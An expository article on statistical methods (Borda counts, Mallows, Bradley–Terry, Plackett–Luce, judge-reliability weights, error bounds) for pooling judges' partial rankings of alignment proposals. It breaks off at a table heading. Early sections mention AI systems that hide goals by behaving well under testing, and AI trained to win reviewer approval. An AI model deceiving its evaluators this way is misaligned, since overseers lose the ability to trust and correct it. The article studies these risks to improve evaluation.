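# Pooling Partial Rankings from Many Judges to Score Alignment Proposals That Cannot Be Verified

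## Why alignment proposals are ranked instead of checked

An alignment proposal is a plan or research project for making AI systems act as their developers intend. Some proposals are training methods, some are ways of inspecting a model's internals, and some are arguments about which dangers deserve work. Funders, laboratories and contest organisers must choose among these proposals, and there are usually more than one person has time to read. One way to choose is to ask many judges, human or AI, to each rank a handful of proposals. Each judge's ordering is called a partial ranking because it covers only the proposals that judge has read. A statistical model then combines the partial rankings into a single number for each proposal, called its pooled score.

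The method is common outside AI. Anish Athalye describes a large hackathon, a timed software-building contest, where 100 judges had 90 minutes to judge the work of 1,000 participants. No judge could see every project. A computer sent the judges from project to project, and they decided only whether each one was better or worse than the previous one. The computer turned these comparisons into a ranking, and a panel of five then looked more closely at the top ten. Hackathon judges can usually watch the software run, but judges of alignment proposals often have nothing comparable to observe.

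### Where testing gives out

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers cannot see for themselves. The standard example is an AI that guards a vault whose cameras someone might tamper with. In *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, John Maxwell suggested training the system to predict what hypothetical extra sensors would show. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report that set out the problem, objected that the system might instead learn to predict whatever process had produced the training data about those sensors, which would bring back the original problem.

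No one can settle that exchange by running the proposal. Researchers could learn something by training a small model on imaginary sensors, but the dispute is about a future system capable enough to model its overseers well. It is also about what that system would believe, which no current tool can reliably detect. A model that pursued a hidden goal would have good reason to behave well in a test.

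Even once the system is built, the decisive test might be too dangerous to run, because it would mean giving an advanced AI the chance to do harm and seeing whether it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, bases its argument on this point. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide how much a proxy result implies about the real system, and there are no clear criteria for that decision.

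Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The second condition matters because people do some fuzzy tasks well. Few could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, but people get it right. On research questions, however, whole fields have been wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. The delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment the event that exposes a mistaken consensus might be the release of a misaligned system.

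Some alignment research is much easier to judge than proposals that cannot be verified. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is "number go up" research, where a clear metric measures success, such as how well a model predicts internet text or how often it cheats on a task. Normal science, such as biology, is harder. Judging an experiment takes interpretation and taste, but scientists can draw new predictions from the result and test them, and in some fields they can check a proof. Neither is possible in conceptual research, where people think and argue until they come to a view, but never get to see the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. A good part of alignment work is also conceptual, including theories of agency, accounts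 of how AI might go wrong, overall strategies, and safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe to use).

Proposals that can only be ranked now can become testable later. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if it can't be tested before people need the answer. Ideas about AI systems that deceive their trainers began as pure theory, but researchers can now run experiments on some of them. So the proposals that most need ranking at any moment are those that researchers can't yet test.

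Researchers disagree about how much alignment work is hard to verify. Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment work is about as checkable as biology or physics, and is cautiously optimistic that it can help researchers build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans. Bowkis and colleagues see a problem in the experimental work itself, because an experiment can be sound even when the inference from it to a more capable model is not. The two accounts nearly agree about the final step, since Carlsmith also regards assembling the evidence into a safety case as partly conceptual. The more pessimistic account seems the better guide for ranking proposals, because a judge has to say what a proposal would do for future systems, and good experiments answer only part of that question.

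Experts do not agree on the answer either. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. When experts disagree this much, a single expert's verdict depends heavily on who is asked, which is the practical reason to ask many.

### The builder/breaker tournament

In about 2022, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum sketched a contest along these lines. Forum members were discussing whether to offer a large prize for solving alignment, but nobody could say what test a winning entry would have to pass. The contributor was very probably Maxwell, who also wrote in the discussion of latent knowledge that a builder/breaker tournament "could be cool". Christiano replied that his group was planning a narrower contest, for proposals on latent knowledge only.

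Each match in the tournament has one builder, who puts forward a proposal for safe AI, one breaker, who tries to show that it would fail, and a judge, who moderates. The organisers form new trios each round. By the end of a round, each judge has watched several matches and ranks the builders against one another and, separately, the breakers. The organisers pool these rankings to decide which builders and breakers advance, and award prizes at the end of the tournament. The author preferred written debates, partly because anonymity would help judges stay impartial, and wanted leading alignment researchers as judges, at least in the later rounds. Repeated tournaments were supposed to help the field learn which problems to work on. If every breaker started raising the same problem, builders would have a strong reason to solve it.

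The original text suggested that, if judges were scarce, contestants could be required to judge other people's matches as a condition of entry. The author later withdrew this suggestion because contestants could improve their own chances by ranking strong rivals low, and suggested paying judges in cash instead.

The other edit concerns luck in the pairings. Suppose builder A faces a strong breaker and builder B a weak one. B's proposal looks sturdier, and a judge who saw both matches cannot easily tell whether that is because of the proposal or the weak attack. The suggested remedy is for the judge to watch each builder against each breaker, so that both proposals face the same opposition. This works, but two proposals now take four matches, and five proposals against five breakers would take twenty-five, so each judge covers fewer proposals.

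The sketch has the organisers pool the judges' scores but gives no formula for doing so. It also has no way to tell a sound proposal from one whose flaw none of the breakers thought of.

Something close to the breaker's half of the contest already exists. The website AI-Plans has collected written criticisms of alignment plans, and *Review of alignment plan critiques* prints them with importance ratings from 0 to 100. One criticism, rated 30, is of a plan to train AI on the Nash equilibrium of human preferences, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The critic rightly points out that the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is bad for everyone, but wrongly adds that some games, such as Hawk–Dove, have no equilibrium. Hawk–Dove has several, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. Judges who know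 the theorem will discount that part of the criticism, but others may be impressed by it.

Hiding who wrote a proposal protects against deference to reputation, but it also leaves judges with only the text. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. People who read a colleague's work usually have some evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get things right, and they rely on it. Losing that evidence matters more when the builder may be an AI system trained to produce work that people approve of.

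### Four ways a judge goes wrong

A village cake competition shows how a judge's ranking can differ from the cakes' true quality. There are a dozen cakes, each judge tastes four, and scores run from 0 to 10.

Judges differ in harshness, the constant amount by which a judge scores lower than others do (or higher, if the judge is lenient). If a harsh judge takes two points off each of four cakes, a cake worth 7 gets a 5 and loses to a cake worth 6 scored by a neutral judge. Asking for rankings instead of scores removes this problem, because subtracting two points from all four cakes doesn't change their order. But the order doesn't show whether the four were a strong batch or a weak one, so a cake ranked last in a strong batch looks the same as one ranked last in a weak batch. Only judges who have tasted cakes from both batches can show how the batches compare.

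Another judge loves lemon. This is personal taste, the part of a judgement specific to one judge and one cake. Someone else on the panel will find lemon sour, and over many independent judges the two reactions roughly cancel. A third judge mixes up the plates, or has eaten too much sugar by the fourth slice to judge it well. Such carelessness also tends to cancel. Taste and carelessness are hard to tell apart from a single tasting, but the lemon lover will favour the lemon cake again next week, while the judge who mixed up the plates will probably make a different mistake.

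Now suppose one cake has beautiful icing and a raw middle, and every judge gets a slice from the edge. All of them overrate it. This is shared bias, an error that most judges make in the same direction. For any one judge and one cake,

score = true quality + shared bias − harshness + personal taste + carelessness.

Averaging over a large panel shrinks the last two terms towards zero but does not reduce shared bias. Suppose that taste and carelessness together give a single score a standard deviation of 2 points, that the raw cake gains 1.5 points from its icing, and that a rival that gains nothing from its icing is really 1 point better. Every judge tastes both cakes, so harshness cancels out. If the errors follow a bell curve and the judges err independently, a panel of four wrongly gives the raw cake the higher average about 64% of the time, and a panel of a hundred does so about 96% of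 the time.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect shared bias in alignment. Human reviewers share blind spots, and whole bodies of research rest on common assumptions. In their example, ten papers all support the safety of a new model, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The same problem arises with ten judges who hold the same theory. It may be worse with AI judges, since copies of one model share their weights and training data.

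Selection makes the problem worse. When training rewards an AI system for research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. A repeated tournament with prizes would put similar pressure on human builders, who would learn what persuades the judges as well as what withstands the breakers' attacks. Bowkis and colleagues list careful selection and training of judges, structured deliberation and adversarial review among the ways to improve human judgement, but they expect these to fall short.

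### Two meanings of recovering quality

Saying that a pooled score recovers a proposal's quality can mean either that the score matches how well the proposal would work or that it matches what a very large panel of experts would conclude if they had all read everything. The difference between these two targets is the experts' shared bias.

If two independent panels of judges produce nearly the same ranking, the effects of personal taste and carelessness have mostly averaged out, and the scores are probably close to those a large panel would give. The agreement is very little evidence that the scores are correct, because both panels share the same bias. A better analysis of the same rankings can't detect that bias without other information, because a good proposal and a worse one that every judge overrates by the right amount produce identical data.

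Measuring shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in for research on supervising AI that would also work here. One is a set of tasks that specialists can judge well and non-specialists cannot, with the specialists' answers treated as the truth when checking everyone else. The other is finished research whose results the AI systems under test have not seen. Because both are stand-ins, somebody would still have to argue that judges who do well on questions with known answers also do well on plans for systems nobody has built, and that argument is itself a fuzzy judgement. Evidence from alignment proposals themselves is scarce. The TASTE benchmark is one of the few sources, and where experts supply its reference answers, it is primarily evidence about expert opinion.

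The experts' ranking also depends partly on who chooses the experts. Carlsmith raises this problem when he asks who decides what counts as "top-human-expert" alignment research. A panel made up mostly of people who value conceptual work would favor different proposals than a panel made up mostly of experimenters. Adding more members in the same proportions would make each panel more certain of its own ranking without bringing the two rankings closer together.

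Still, the expert verdict is worth having. A funder with two hundred proposals and a deadline has to choose before anyone knows which ones work. Carlsmith rates the human record on conceptual questions as weak, but still thinks people get some signal by thinking hard about them. If a pooled score took little effort to produce and was reliably close to what the whole field would say after reading everything, it would be an improvement on three tired reviewers per proposal, but a poor reason to switch on a system that might be dangerous.

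## Models that turn partial rankings into scores

A method for pooling partial rankings has to compare proposals that no single judge has read together. The methods in common use differ mainly in what they assume about how a judge arrives at an ordering. A small example shows the differences. Four judges each read three of four proposals, A to D, and rank them from best to worst:

- Judge 1: A > B > C
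- Judge 2: B > A > D
- Judge 3: A > D > C
- Judge 4: C > B > D

Each proposal has three readers, and every pair of proposals has two readers in common. Real panels are rarely this tidy.

### Borda counts

The Borda count awards points for rank. In a batch of three, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points, B gets 4, C gets 2 (both from Judge 4) and D gets 1. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) classes the Borda count as a positional scoring rule, which assigns a fixed number of points to each rank and adds them up. Plurality voting is another such rule, with one point for first place and none for the rest. It would give A 2 points, B and C 1 each, and D 0.

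A proposal's Borda total counts how many times judges ranked it above another proposal. The method's weakness is that it doesn't account for how good those other proposals were. If one judge gets the three best proposals out of a hundred and another gets the three worst, the winner of each batch earns 2 points. When organisers assign batches at random and every proposal has dozens of readers, each proposal is compared with a roughly similar mix of strong and weak ones. With only three readers per proposal, a good proposal can get a low total because its batches contained other strong ones.

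### Mallows: the ordering that contradicts the judges least

The Mallows model assumes that there is one central ordering of all the proposals and that each judge reports a noisy copy of it. The noise is measured in Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The probability that a judge reports a particular ranking is

P(ranking) = e^(−d) / Z,

where d is the distance between that ranking and the central one, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For a partial ranking, only the pairs the judge actually ranked count. Raman and Joachims (2014), in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, use this form for students who rank one another's coursework. With three items, a judge reproduces the central order 49% of the time, gives each of the two orders with one pair reversed 18% of the time, and reverses the whole list 2.4% of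 the time. Other versions multiply d by a constant, so that judges can be noisier or more exact.

The best-fitting central order, called the Kemeny consensus, has the smallest total distance from the judges' rankings. The four judges in the example make twelve pairwise judgments in total. They agree that A beats C, A beats D and B beats D, but split one against one on A and B, B and C, and C and D. Any ordering therefore contradicts at least three judgments, and five orderings contradict exactly three: ABCD, ABDC, ACBD, BACD and BADC. All five fit the model equally well.

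Ties like this become rarer with more judges. The search for the best ordering, however, gets much harder as the number of proposals grows. Twenty proposals have about 2.4 quintillion possible orderings, and Lu and Boutilier (2010) point out in *The Unavailable Candidate Model* that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Programs usually compute a good approximation instead.

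The Mallows model also produces an order without showing how far apart the proposals are. It penalizes reversing two nearly equal proposals as much as reversing an excellent one and a terrible one, although Raman and Joachims also test a variant that weights each reversal by the estimated difference in quality. An order is sometimes enough. Lu and Boutilier give the example of a hiring committee that needs to know whom to ask next if its favourites take other jobs. A funder can likewise work down a list until the money runs out, but needs scores to tell whether the fifth proposal is nearly as good as the fourth.

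### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry: scores behind each comparison

Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 gives each proposal a hidden score, s. When a judge compares two proposals, each makes an impression equal to its score plus some random error drawn from a bell curve, and the judge prefers the one that made the better impression. If the errors are scaled so that their difference has a standard deviation of 1, then

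P(A beats B) = Φ(s_A − s_B),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic curve, which has a similar shape and is easier to work with:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Giving each proposal a positive weight w = e^s is often convenient, because the formula then becomes w_A / (w_A + w_B). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

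Both models place all the proposals on a single line. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry A beats C 88% of the time. If most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of scores fits their rankings well. The basic models also treat judges as interchangeable, so they count both personal taste and carelessness as random error. A judge's harshness doesn't affect the scores, because judges only rank the proposals.

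### Plackett–Luce: whole rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of any length. It describes a judge who picks the best proposal in the batch, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to weight. The chance of Judge 1's ranking is

P(A > B > C) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C).

With two proposals, only one factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model doesn't require judges to rank a batch strictly from the top down, which few people do. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) describes an equivalent process in which the judge forms an impression of every proposal at once, as in Thurstone's model, and sorts the proposals by those impressions. The only difference from Thurstone's model is that the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided,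 instead of the bell curve.

Hunter proves that, under this model, the chance that a judge ranks A above B does not depend on which other proposals are in the batch. Organisers can therefore combine rankings from a batch of three with rankings from a batch of ten without adjustment. Hunter gives the example of judges at a fair who each rank only the few entries they see.

The same property is the model's most doubtful assumption. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, state it as Luce's axiom, under which the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose a batch contains one plan for inspecting a model's internals and two nearly identical plans for training by debate, and a judge is evenly torn between the two approaches. If all three plans have equal weights, Plackett–Luce puts the inspection plan first a third of the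 time, but a judge who regards the debate plans as one idea would put it first half the time. This could easily happen, because alignment proposals often come in families of close variants.

### Fitting the scores

The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the judges' rankings most probable. If all four proposals had equal weights, each of the six possible orders of a batch would be equally likely, and the chance of getting these four rankings would be (1/6)⁴, or about 0.0008. Some other weights make these rankings more probable. Hajek and colleagues note that the logarithm of the likelihood is concave in the scores, which means that any local maximum is also the global maximum, so any method that keeps increasing the likelihood will reach it.

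A judge who ranks three proposals makes two choices, because the last place goes to whatever is left. The four judges chose A three times, B three times, C once and D once. Hunter's method starts with every weight at 1 and calculates how many times judges would be expected to choose each proposal. A was available in three choices among three proposals and one choice between two, so its expected number is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5. Judges chose it 3 times, twice as often as expected, so its weight doubles to 2. The same calculation gives B a weight of 1.5, C 0.5 and D 0.4. The method then recalculates the expected numbers with the new weights and repeats until the weights stop changing.

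The weights settle at ratios of about 3.78, 1.88, 0.39 and 0.36. Their logarithms are the scores:

A = 1.33, B = 0.63, C = −0.93, D = −1.02.

Under these scores the four rankings have a joint probability of about 0.0074, more than nine times their probability under equal weights. A computer fits scores to real contests in moments. Hunter's rule took 26 rounds to fit scores for 83 drivers over the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season.

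The two judges who read both A and B split evenly, but the fitted chance that A beats B is 67% because of indirect evidence. Everyone who compared A with C or D preferred A, while Judge 4 ranked C above B. Pooling can therefore compare proposals that few or no judges have read side by side.

In the Plackett–Luce fit, C and D are almost level, with C beating D 52% of the time, although C has twice as many Borda points as D. Judge 4's first place for C and Judge 3's preference for D over C each count as one choice. C is slightly ahead because it was available for five choices and D for six.

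### Scores have no natural zero

Adding 10 to all four scores changes none of the probabilities, because the formulas depend only on differences between scores. The rankings therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. Common ways to choose the constant are to make the scores add up to zero, as here, to make the weights add up to one, or to set one proposal's score to zero.

The choice of reference point also affects the error bars. Turner and colleagues reanalyse a tasting of six brands of chocolate pudding. With the first brand fixed at zero, the other brands' scores have standard errors of about 0.19, compared with about 0.12 when scores are measured from the average brand. The first figure is larger because it includes the uncertainty about the first brand.

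Because the scores have no true zero, a score of 1.33 places A above the average of these four proposals but does not show whether A would work. Four excellent proposals and four hopeless ones could produce the same rankings and so the same scores. A 1.33 from this contest also cannot be compared with a 1.33 from another unless some proposals appeared in both. An organiser could put a well-known plan into many batches as a fixed point, but judges would still only be saying which proposals they think are better than that plan.

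### When the fit runs to infinity

Suppose Judge 4 had instead ranked B > C > D. Then no judge would rank C or D above A or B. The Borda totals can still be computed, and are 5, 5, 1 and 1, but the Plackett–Luce fit fails.

By symmetry, the best fit gives A and B the same score and C and D the same lower score, which leaves only the gap between the two groups to find. A gap of 3 gives the four rankings a joint probability of 0.0447, a gap of 5 gives 0.0596, and a gap of 10 gives 0.06248. As the gap widens, the probability keeps rising towards 0.0625, the chance of calling four coin flips correctly, but never reaches it, so no gap fits best.

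In 1957, Lester Ford identified the condition that prevents this. For every way of splitting the proposals into two groups, some judge must have ranked a member of the second group above a member of the first. The condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite Bradley–Terry fit, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that this holds for many ways of fixing the constant. Hunter extends the condition to Plackett–Luce. The original four rankings meet it only because Judge 4 ranked C above B, the one judgment that places either of the weaker proposals above either of the stronger ones.

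The problem is common when each proposal has few readers. In the NASCAR season, four drivers came last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to leave them out. If two hundred equally good proposals each had three readers, and every reader ranked three proposals at random, about fifteen proposals would come first in all their batches or last in all of them, and so get infinite scores purely by luck.

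The standard remedy is a prior, an assumption made in advance about which scores are plausible. Raman and Joachims assume that scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 9, then find the most probable scores given both the rankings and that prior. In the changed example, this gives A and B scores of about 1.5 and C and D scores of about −1.5. A narrower curve, with variance 1, gives 0.7 and −0.7. Turner and colleagues get a similar effect by adding an imaginary "ghost" item of fixed strength. By default, each real item gets half a win and half a loss against it, which gives scores of about 1.2 and −1.2. The order comes from the judges' rankings in all three cases, but the size of the gap depends largely on the choice of prior.

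A prior also moderates scores that rest on very little evidence. In Hunter's fit without a prior, P. Jones, who entered one race and finished fourth, scored 4.15, while M. Martin, who entered all 36 and finished about twelfth on average, scored 2.08. A prior pulls both scores towards the middle, but pulls Jones's much further. A funder would want the same adjustment for a proposal that only one judge has read and ranked highly.

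A prior can mislead because it produces scores even where there is no evidence. The comparison graph links two proposals when some judge has ranked both. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, the rankings don't show how the pieces compare. In that case, Turner and colleagues' software reports an error if the user switches the ghost item off, but by default the ghost item is on and the software returns a full set of scores. Those scores depend on the assumption that the two pieces are about equally good on average, so it helps to check that the graph is connected before relying on them.

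### Breaking rankings into pairs

Many programs can handle only pairs, so analysts often split each ranking into pairs. For example, A > B > C becomes A > B, A > C and B > C, and a ranking of ten items becomes 45 pairs. Analysts then fit the Bradley–Terry model as if every pair were a separate judgment.

Pairs taken from the same ranking aren't all independent. A judge who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) therefore treats splitting rankings into pairs as fitting a misspecified model, one that wrongly assumes the pairs are independent. Error bars that count each pair as new evidence will usually be too narrow. Hajek and colleagues study a more cautious method that uses only pairs with no proposal in common, which are independent under Plackett–Luce. This gives only one pair from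 a ranking of three proposals and five from a ranking of ten.

The estimates themselves usually survive. When judges fully order everything they read, simple breaking does about as well as fitting whole rankings, according to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017). With only four judges, though, the choice of method still shows:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
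| Bradley–Terry on all pairs | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Plackett–Luce on whole rankings | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

Breaking the rankings into pairs counts Judge 4's first place for C as two wins, which raises the chance that C beats D from 52% to 67%. Four judges are too few for a funder to tell whether C or D is better.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that when judges leave part of their batch unordered, breaking their answers into pairs and weighting every pair equally can give estimates that stay wrong however much data comes in. Suppose each judge reads three proposals with true weights of 2, 1 and 1 but names only the worst. Each answer yields two pairs, in which the other two proposals beat the one named. The strongest proposal should beat either rival 67% of the time, but it wins 71% of its recorded pairs, and adding more judges doesn't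 correct the error. An organiser can avoid the problem by asking every judge to rank the whole batch.

Berker and colleagues suggest choosing among these methods by splitting the judges at random into two halves, applying each method to both halves, and keeping the method whose two results agree best on average over many splits. When they generated rankings from a known statistical model, this procedure picked the maximum-likelihood method for that model. They designed it partly because they doubt that a true ordering always exists, especially where people legitimately differ. There is a correct answer to whether an alignment proposal would work, but judges asked which proposals deserve money may also be weighing one danger against another. Splitting the panel is a sensible way to check how noisy a method is, but it doesn't detect bias that the judges share.

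### A reliability number for each judge

So far every judge has counted equally. Raman and Joachims give each judge a number η, the judge's reliability, which multiplies the gap between scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(s_A − s_B))).

When two proposals' scores differ by 1, a judge with η = 1 prefers the higher-scored one 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with η = 2 and falls to 57% with η = 0.3, while a judge with η = 0 chooses at random. The same multiplier works in the Thurstone, Plackett–Luce and Mallows models. Crowd-BT, an older model used as a baseline in *Who can we trust?* (2026), instead estimates how often each judge reports a comparison the wrong way round.

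The scores and the judges' reliabilities depend on each other, so Raman and Joachims estimate them in turn. They first fit the scores with every η set to 1, then hold the scores fixed and find the η that best explains each judge's rankings. They refit the scores using those reliabilities and repeat the process, for ten rounds in their experiments. Each step improves the fit, but when both scores and reliabilities are being estimated, a single peak is no longer guaranteed, so the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

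In the four-proposal example, the first round gives reliabilities of about 0.85 for Judge 2, 2 for Judge 3 and 0.3 for Judge 4. Judge 1's ranking matches the pooled order exactly, so a larger η always fits it better and the estimate grows without limit. The remedy is again a prior, this time on the reliabilities. If that prior is loose enough to leave the other three estimates roughly unchanged, the next fit of the scores puts C below D, because Judge 4, the one who liked C, now has little weight and Judge 3, who preferred D to C, has much more. Judge 3 gained that weight mainly by agreeing with the others about A.

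The scale of the reliabilities is arbitrary, like the zero of the scores, because doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by requiring the reliabilities to multiply to 1. It also shows why reliabilities can be worth estimating. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, a model that treated them alike gave biased scores. As the data grew, its confidence intervals narrowed around those biased scores and contained the true values less and less often.

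### Why reliability is closeness to the pooled ranking

The fit assesses a judge's "reliability" only against the pooled scores, which come from the judges. A high number therefore cannot establish that a judge is usually right, although the word suggests it. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that their version of the number does not measure objective correctness.

In Xu and colleagues' model, reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A panel that tends to prefer good proposals and a panel that tends to prefer bad ones can therefore produce identical data. The model excludes the second possibility by requiring every reliability to be positive. This assumption is reasonable in most settings, but no number of rankings can test it.

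A judge's closeness to the pooled ranking can still be useful evidence of reliability. If judges make independent mistakes and most of them do better than chance, a judge who often disagrees with everyone else is probably careless. Raman and Joachims were able to use such disagreement to identify simulated graders who answered at random. The inference weakens when judges share a bias or belong to rival schools of thought. If seven members of a panel value conceptual alignment research and the other three dismiss it, the three would tend to get lower reliability estimates, and the pooled scores would be closer to the majority's view than a plain average.

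Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which the minority is right in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. Three judges compare answers to a coding problem. One answer is correct but terse, another is polished but has a fatal bug, and a third is incomplete. The only coding expert on the panel prefers the correct answer to the polished one 62% of the time, while the two generalists each prefer the polished one 85% of the time. If the judges are weighted equally, the correct answer beats the polished one only 31% of the time. More comparisons from the same three judges only make the wrong order look more certain.

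The expert on this panel has a different opinion about particular answers but is no noisier than the other judges, so a single reliability number per judge can't represent the panel. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the model for each judge's consistent preferences among items. In their example, all three judges then have the same sensitivity to the consensus, and the expert's preference shows up separately as a disagreement. The consensus still puts the polished answer first, but the analyst can now see that one judge consistently disagrees, and someone who can read code must then find out why.

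This richer model requires many more comparisons from each judge. In its main form, each judge's own comparisons must link all the items together, so judges who read only three proposals out of two hundred don't provide enough. Yu and colleagues extend the model to judges with gaps in their comparisons, but only by adding assumptions about how the judges' scores are related.

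## Theory: how many judgments are enough

When the comparison graph is in two separate pieces, more readings help only if some judge reads proposals from both. An organiser must therefore first make sure that chains of shared judges connect all the proposals.

Sending each proposal to the best-qualified judges can split the graph. *Optimal Allocation of Proposals to Reviewers to Facilitate Effective Ranking* (Cook, Golany and colleagues, 2005) points out that this policy tends to sort research proposals into groups with no judge in common. In the paper's example, two judges agree on the order of three excellent proposals and three other judges agree on the order of four mediocre ones, but the funding board cannot merge the lists. The same thing would happen in alignment if specialists in model internals read only plans about model internals and theorists read only theory.

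Cook and colleagues address this by choosing batches within each judge's expertise so that as many pairs of proposals as possible share at least one judge. In their simulations with 20 proposals and 40 judges reading three to five each, the best assignment covered every pair. With 40 proposals and 80 judges, each qualified to read about a quarter of the proposals and reading three or four, even the best assignment left 54% of pairs without a common judge.

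Covering every pair becomes impractical as the number of items grows. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) considers designs in which every judge reads k items and every item has k readers. An item then shares a judge with at most k(k − 1) others, so batches of three can cover all pairs among at most seven items. A hundred items would need batches of at least 11, and a thousand would need at least 33. Unless every pair is covered, the true order cannot be recovered with certainty, because swapping two neighbours in that order that no judge has read together would not change anyone's ranking. Connecting the graph takes far fewer readings, and the practical question is how much accuracy is lost by relying on indirect comparisons.

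### Error and the number of readings

Hajek and colleagues work out how many judgments are needed when m judges each read k of n proposals and rank them as the Plackett–Luce model describes. The total number of readings is mk, so each proposal has mk/n readers on average. They first prove that no method can make the average squared error shrink faster than in inverse proportion to the number of readings per proposal. This holds even if the analyst sees each judge's raw impression of every proposal as a number, which is more than any ranking reveals. Halving the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) therefore takes about four times as many readings. Total readings must also grow at least in proportion to n, since otherwise the number of readings per proposal would fall as proposals were added.

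Accuracy also depends on how well connected the graph is. Hajek and colleagues measure this by the graph's spectral gap, which is computed from a matrix that records which proposals were ranked by the same judge. The gap is zero when the graph is in two pieces, small when only a few comparisons join two large groups of proposals, and large when every sizeable group has many comparisons with the rest. The guaranteed accuracy of the maximum-likelihood scores improves as the gap grows.

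The spectral gap is the smallest of n − 1 numbers, called eigenvalues, that always add up to the total number of readings. A second lower limit on the error is proportional to the sum of their reciprocals, which is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Giving each judge a random batch makes them nearly equal. Hajek and colleagues prove that about n log n readings are then enough, where log is the natural logarithm. Any assignment needs at least on the order of n readings, so the best possible design could need fewer readings than random batches by at most a factor of about log n, which is 4.6 for 100 proposals and 9.2 for 10,000.

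The logarithm arises partly because a random draw can leave some proposals unread. If 100 judges each independently draw three of 100 proposals, about five proposals will have no reader. Each additional reading per proposal, on average, divides that number by about 2.7, so with n proposals it takes an average of roughly log n readings each before the draw is likely to include every proposal. An organiser can avoid this particular problem by giving every proposal the same number of readers.

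The n log n result describes how the number of readings required grows, but it is useless for deciding how many to collect. Taken literally, the proved guarantee would need nearly three billion readings to ensure a typical error of 1 for 100 proposals with true scores between −1 and 1. Hajek and colleagues' simulations are far more encouraging. With 1,024 items and 16 to 128 readings of each, the error in the fitted scores approached the second lower limit as readings increased, which makes that limit the better figure for planning.

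### A worked example

The second limit is a Cramér–Rao bound, a standard statistical floor on the error of unbiased methods, meaning those whose errors average out to zero over many repeated panels. In its simplest form it is

average squared error ≥ c × (n − 1)² / (n × mk),

where c = 1 / (1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / k).

For batches of three, c is about 2.57. With 100 proposals and 100 judges reading three each, the average squared error is at least 2.57 × 99² / (100 × 300) = 0.84, so the typical error is at least 0.92 score units. If the errors follow a bell curve, pooled scores this noisy put two proposals 1 unit apart in the wrong order about 22% of the time. One judge who read both would order them wrongly 27% of the time, so pooling does little better on that pair than a single direct comparison.

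With ten times as many judges, the floor falls to 0.29 and the chance of reversing the pair drops to under 1%. That takes 3,000 readings, or 30 per proposal.

The floor is slightly too low for small panels because it assumes that judges compare every pair equally often. A hundred batches of three contain at most 300 of the 4,950 pairs, and for random batches the fuller form of the bound gives a floor of about 1.1. However, the bound is for the least favourable set of true scores, and it doesn't apply to methods that use a prior, because those are biased towards the middle. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, a well-chosen prior might reduce the typical error to roughly 0.7. But giving every proposal the same score would produce an error of only 1, so the organiser has not learned very much from three readings of each proposal.

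Larger batches extract more from each reading, because a judge who reads ten proposals compares each of them with nine others. The table keeps the total at 300 readings of 100 proposals:

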